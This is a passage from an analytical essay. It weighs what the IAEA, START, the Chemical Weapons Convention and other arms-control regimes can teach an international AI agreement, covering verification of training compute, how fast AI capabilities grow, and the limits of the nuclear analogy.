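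This is plausible, particularly for poorer countries that could not easily develop the technology alone. But the best evidence is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the study describes but does not use for this purpose. Iran accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief, complied while the relief lasted, and cut back its compliance after the United States withdrew it. The benefit was large, and Iran knew exactly what it would get. A training course is worth much less to a government than the end of an oil embargo. An AI agreement might need a comparable benefit, such as access to advanced chips or to the strongest models. Access through a company's servers would be a better incentive than a copy of the weights, since the company could cut it off after a violation.

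Benefits may also affect who applies for jobs. Wasil and colleagues quote the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists wrote in 1946 about the international control of atomic energy. It warned that a purely policing job "does not appeal to the imagination" and would attract the sort of people who had joined Prohibition squads. If the agency also developed peaceful atomic energy, its staff could take pride in creating something. Wasil and colleagues think the same would be true of AI. They want technical staff who can interpret tests of dangerous abilities, judge developers' arguments that a system is safe, and invent ways to detect violations, and people with these skills have other job offers.

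The argument has never been properly tested, because governments did not create the agency that the 1946 report proposed, and the IAEA and the OPCW both combine inspection with help for peaceful uses, so neither shows how a body that only polices would recruit staff. Combining the two tasks could also be a problem if staff who promote a technology are reluctant to criticize the countries using it.

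### How quickly an agreement would have to adapt

Wasil and colleagues also argue that an AI agreement must keep up with technical change. They mention that New START has had difficulty with hypersonic weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention with synthetic biology. The convention's members meet annually, but they assess new science and decide on further measures at a full review conference held every five years.

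Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, give a sense of how long five years is in AI. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

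The following table shows how much the horizon would grow at that pace over some of the intervals in these agreements.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between regular IAEA board meetings | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Between Wassenaar plenaries | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| From the 2025 finding on Iran to its referral | 15 | 4.2 | 18 times |
| Between biological weapons review conferences | 60 | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

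The last figure should not be taken as a forecast, because it would turn 27 hours into about 1,400 years of full-time work, and it is unclear what a task of that length would be. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the pace continuing, since the horizon would still grow about 300-fold between review conferences if doubling took twice as long.

Frequent meetings alone would not solve the problem. The IAEA board meets every quarter and still took 15 months to report Iran after finding it in violation. An AI agreement would probably have to let technical staff revise details such as the FLOP ceiling, though member states could perhaps vote to overrule them. This would make expertise even more important, but governments would have to give up more control than they have usually been willing to.

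### A treaty for two or a wider body

One possible design is a treaty between the United States and China that borrows from START. Another is a wider body that represents the whole world but gives the leading AI states permanent seats or extra votes. The paper does not choose a single design, and it leaves open what such a body should be able to do by itself and how far it should depend on the Security Council.

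The United States and China are both permanent members of the UN Security Council and could veto any measure against themselves. The Council might punish a smaller country that built a secret data centre, but it could not punish either of the two states whose compliance matters most. The cases suggest that enforcement between those two would have to work as it did under START, where each side kept to the limits because the other would otherwise have abandoned them. A wider body might still be useful for dealing with other countries.

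A two-party treaty would also be vulnerable to the parties' other disputes. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators largely kept nuclear weapons separate from their other disagreements. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this separation is no longer possible. Russia now refuses to discuss arms control apart from the wider relationship, and China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

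Wasil is cautious about whether an AI agreement is feasible. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before governments set up the IAEA, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable threat. He thinks governments might seriously consider an agreement if more of them came to accept the danger. He expects decades of fairly good compliance, but also periods of friction.

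Wasil doesn't think this makes agreements pointless, because he wants them only to delay advanced AI while a joint international laboratory works out how to build it safely. He writes that the laboratory may have "10, 30, or 50 years".

Some prominent forecasts now put advanced AI much closer than that. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. OpenAI said in September that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates assume no international agreement, while Wasil was describing how long one might hold back development outside the laboratory, so they don't contradict him. But they mean that governments would have to act very soon, whereas eleven years passed between the Acheson-Lilienthal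 report and the founding of the IAEA.

New START was in force for 15 years, but Russia took part fully for only about the first nine. The United States left the Iran deal after two years. It therefore looks possible for an AI agreement to last ten years if the two powers stay committed. Fifty years would require a series of treaties, like those that limited American and Soviet or Russian strategic weapons, with interruptions, between 1972 and 2026.

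Lapses in compliance would also be more dangerous for AI than they have been for missiles. Rearming takes months or years, whereas the hypothetical 100 MW data centre described earlier could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 40 days. A period of friction that a nuclear treaty could survive might give a state enough time to train the system the agreement was meant to delay.

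## Whether AI is enough like missiles, uranium and chemicals

These lessons are useful only if AI is similar enough to the older technologies. Many writers doubt that it is, though most of them were discussing the nuclear comparison in general, not the 2024 study. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, including the 2024 one. Hatz lists the usual criticisms of an "IAEA for AI": the IAEA itself has trouble with enforcement, software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions can respond, private companies do much of the development, and governments disagree about the danger. Wasil made some of these points himself.

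The objections below about the technology, copying and politics come from that wider debate. The last objection is to the study's own choice and use of cases.

### Missiles are easier to recognise than models

The American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory of why some technologies are harder to limit than others. An arms agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating, but inspectors may also learn secrets that would help their own country in a war. Two properties of a technology determine how serious this dilemma is.

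One factor is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell the military or forbidden form of a technology from the civilian or permitted one. It depends on what the two forms look like, how they are made, where they are placed, and how quickly one can become the other. If the two forms are hard to tell apart, watching from outside is rarely enough and inspections are needed.

The other is integration, or how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. This affects how much an inspection gives away. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory might learn how the country makes many drones that the agreement permits.

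Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 (START) | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology (IAEA) and chemical weapons (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 5 cases, the "dead zone", including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology (Biological Weapons Convention) |

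Long-range rockets are good evidence for the theory because the military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart at first and became easier to distinguish. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed when the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits in the SALT talks. Better satellites probably helped, but in their estimates at the time, American intelligence analysts gave more weight to how different the rockets had become.

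Agreements on space weapons became harder to reach over time. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, since satellites were few and easy to identify. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

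In the dead zone, inspections are necessary but reveal too much. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (2024), CISAC's announcement of their talk at Stanford University, also places AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, in the dead zone. AI isn't one of the 24 technologies, so this is a prediction from the theory rather than a finding.

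If the prediction is right, START is a poor guide to AI, because it limited weapons that are hard to mistake for civilian goods. The IAEA had a harder detection problem, but states could accept its inspections because nuclear technology is largely separate from other technology. Chemicals are harder to classify, because armed forces had only narrow uses for chemical weapons but civilian industry uses chemicals everywhere. Companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Wassenaar's lists cover many kinds of goods, and the arrangement avoids the dilemma because it has no inspections.

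In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026), Daley places advanced computing somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is a visible industrial site, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

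Daley expects this to produce a vicious circle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. He recalls the test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

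Data centres are visible, which removes part of the objection. A ceiling on training runs would apply to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors would only have to determine how large a run was, not what the model was for. The power measurements described earlier suggest that this is at least partly possible. But visibility does not solve the problem of integration, which will get worse as armies and companies use AI more.

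An agreement on military uses of AI would face both problems in full. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate behaviour than possession of such technologies, although they would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

### Copies of a model

Model weights are easy to copy, and once a developer has published them nobody can recall them. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, too little for regulators to track. Training itself may also become easier to hide, since start-ups have already trained fairly small models on computers spread across continents.

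Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, offer the most detailed reply. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement alone:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps that record a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

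Operators would declare what they had run on their chips. Inspectors would check the declaration against data from the taps and sensors, and could rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted.

The layers that rely on people are closest to ready. Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and any of them might reveal what they know. But a state could use a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues warn that fewer people could be involved as AI takes over more of the work.

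Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If chips can't yet report their location securely, inspectors can count them and install cameras. An agreement could also require operators to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run models to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

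These are some of the estimates of time and cost.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Software that locates chips by how fast they answer distant servers | Near term; under $1 million over several years | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Secure location reporting built into chips | At least 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
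| Tamper-proof processor attached to each chip to check its work | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters inside chips that count operations | 1.5–4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Replacing 4 million insecure chips | About $120 billion | Baker and colleagues |

The time estimates are rough. Scher and Thiergart have "low confidence" in most of their estimates, which also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* are one author's judgement of the literature.

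Progress since 2024 has not been encouraging. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Of its six verification methods, only physical inspection was ready to use. Nobody had built either of the two designs it recommends as starting points for metering chips.

By the review's figures, if work began in 2026, meters would come into widespread use between about 2031 and 2034. Governments could impose such features fairly easily while only a few companies make advanced chips, but the review estimates that this advantage could fade as early as 2032 or last until about 2036.

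Governments could therefore plausibly check large new training runs by starting with inspectors and adding better hardware later. But using inspectors to make up for missing technology requires more physical access, which Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse because it would expose more secrets.

None of this would undo the release of model weights that are already public. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they doubt that any agreement could stop a given capability from spreading forever. They want verification to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. The copying objection is therefore strong for public models but much weaker for models nobody has trained yet.

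### Private firms and the lack of a Hiroshima

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical, while AI is digital. And AI advances so fast that it may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

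Private ownership is not a decisive obstacle, since OPCW inspectors already visit private chemical plants. Daley imagines a similar arrangement for AI, in which national laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records for an international body. But companies can lobby against such laws. According to Baker and colleagues, technology lobbyists seem to have persuaded the US Congress not to regulate AI by warning that regulation would give China the lead.

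The lack of agreement about AI's danger is a more serious problem. Several writers in Hatz's review contrast it with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. But that response did not lead to an agreement for many years. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968. One explanation Hatz reports is that by then the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Countries agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without a disaster in space to prompt them.

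A shared sense of vulnerability may therefore matter more than a single shocking event, but the United States and China might not have that shared sense. Daley notes that a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

Governments took some diplomatic steps in 2026. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and in November they reached an understanding on the role of humans in military decisions. Singapore has proposed a UN convention, and Finland and Norway have led a declaration.

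These steps suggest that governments take the danger more seriously, but the steps fall far short of an inspection regime. Through a channel or a dialogue, each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it. Declarations normally rely on good faith, and a proposed convention doesn't bind anyone yet. Verifying that a human really made a military decision would be harder than counting warheads, because inspectors would need access to command systems, which are among the things armed forces most want to hide.

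The US-China dialogue could still help make verification possible if it led to joint technical work. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Governments later adopted these methods in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI experts would have to work much faster. The politics are a good reason to expect delay, but not to dismiss the lessons of the older agreements.

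### The choice of five cases

The study's method would have weaknesses even if AI were very much like uranium. Its only stated rule for choosing agreements is that they concern dual-use technologies, and many others would qualify. It could have included the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited warships without any inspections, or the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and allowed very intrusive inspections.

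All five cases are also agreements that governments reached. Apart from the 2001 biological weapons protocol, the study includes no failed talks like those on missiles in 1964 or later on anti-satellite weapons. This makes it hard to learn from the study why some negotiations succeed and others fail.

The paper presents strong inspections as a reason why agreements work, but they may also be a result of states' willingness to comply, since a state that already intends to comply has less to fear from inspectors. A case in which inspections stopped for an unrelated reason would help separate these explanations. New START comes close, because the pandemic first halted its inspections. The United States and Russia seem to have largely kept to the treaty's limits for years afterwards, which suggests that willingness mattered a great deal, at least while satellites could still count the missiles.

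Hatz defends such comparisons on grounds that do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology. She finds that writers also use the nuclear precedent as a source of concepts, warnings and policy options. One concept is deterrence, which some strategists have adapted into the idea that rival states could hold back a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. One warning is the failure of the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. The precedent also widens the range of options, because governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work.

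Her evidence has its own bias because she left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations for AI, so she was less likely to include writers who think it useless. She also accepts that historical events can't be rerun with one thing changed.

Still, some of the study's lessons hold up well under her argument, because a warning that something can happen needs only one good example. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can cheat on a huge scale under a treaty without inspectors, and Iran shows that an agency can find a violation and be unable to stop it. But to support the claim that challenge inspections or benefit-sharing would make an AI agreement work better, the study would need to compare similar agreements with and without those features, which its five cases don't allow.
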